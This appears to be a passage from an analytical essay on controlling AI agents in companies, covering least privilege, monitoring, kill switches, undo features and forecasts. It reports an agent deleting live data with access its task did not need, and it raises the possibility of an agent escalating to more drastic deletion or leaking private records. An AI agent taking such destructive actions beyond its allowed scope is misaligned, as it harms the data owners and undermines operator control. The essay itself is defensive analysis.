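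The guidance is sound, but it lists more than 100 practices, and few companies will adopt them all. It also advises using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. But half of the organisations in Baron's survey already used agents for security or monitoring, and 41% used them to run IT systems. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave advice on using agents in cyber defence, which includes setting explicit limits on what they may do by themselves, monitoring them live and having a way to stop them.

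Many organisations already have some of these controls. In Baron's survey, 53% required human approval or review for sensitive actions, and 49% could disable the identity an agent was using. Only 7% said they had no clear way to cut off an agent's access. But disabling a shared account also stops everything else that uses it, so a company may hesitate to disable one in an emergency.

No one has yet tested whether companies that follow the guidance have fewer accidents. The strongest case is for precautions that a provider builds in for every customer. PocketOS could have used a narrower key but didn't. Within days of the accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The delay protects even customers who have never read any guidance.

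Undo has small drawbacks. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* describes how a Railway customer, meirelon, saw deleted data still listed during the 48 hours, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more drastic way to delete the data. Undo also can't help when an agent has sent private records to the wrong person.

AI could make least privilege much easier to maintain. An agent could find the permissions each account hasn't used in the past 90 days and propose removing them. A person would still need to check the list, because a playbook for malicious insiders may run only once a year, so its permission to disable accounts would look unused. Even so, checking the list would take far less time than reviewing hundreds of accounts by hand.

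### Which precaution will slip first

Organizations will probably neglect least privilege first, because people notice too little access immediately and too much access only after an accident. When an agent can't open a file it needs, it stops working, so someone widens its permissions. Their inventories of agents will probably go out of date next, since people create agents in minutes and have no deadline for retiring them. Undo features and logs are more likely to stay in place because providers can build them in.

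1. If the Cloud Security Alliance repeats Baron's survey by the end of 2027, at least 65% of respondents will again agree that agents often get more access than they need (80%). The share of organisations that give agents dedicated identities will rise above 36% (80%). A product can create an identity automatically, but somebody has to work out what access the job requires.

2. In Strata Identity's next comparable survey, fewer than half of organisations will keep a real-time list of their agents (85%). Tools that find agents automatically should raise the share from 21%, but they will miss some of those that employees start on their own computers.

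3. In the next survey by SANS and Anvilogic, version control for detection rules will still be at least ten percentage points more common than automated pipelines (75%). The gap was 20 points in 2026, and AI should narrow it by writing tests.

4. By the end of 2027, another company will report that an AI agent deleted live data with access that its task didn't require (95%). In most such cases that become public, the company will get most of its data back (75%).

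5. By the end of 2028, a security vendor will publicly blame a fault that affected many customers on a change to an AI agent's model or instructions that it released to all of them at once (50%). Such faults will probably be more common than public accounts of them.

6. When researchers first repeat the sepsis experiment with another company's models, teams will do worse on safety than single agents with most of the models (75%). A safety lead with written requirements will close at least half of the average gap (75%).
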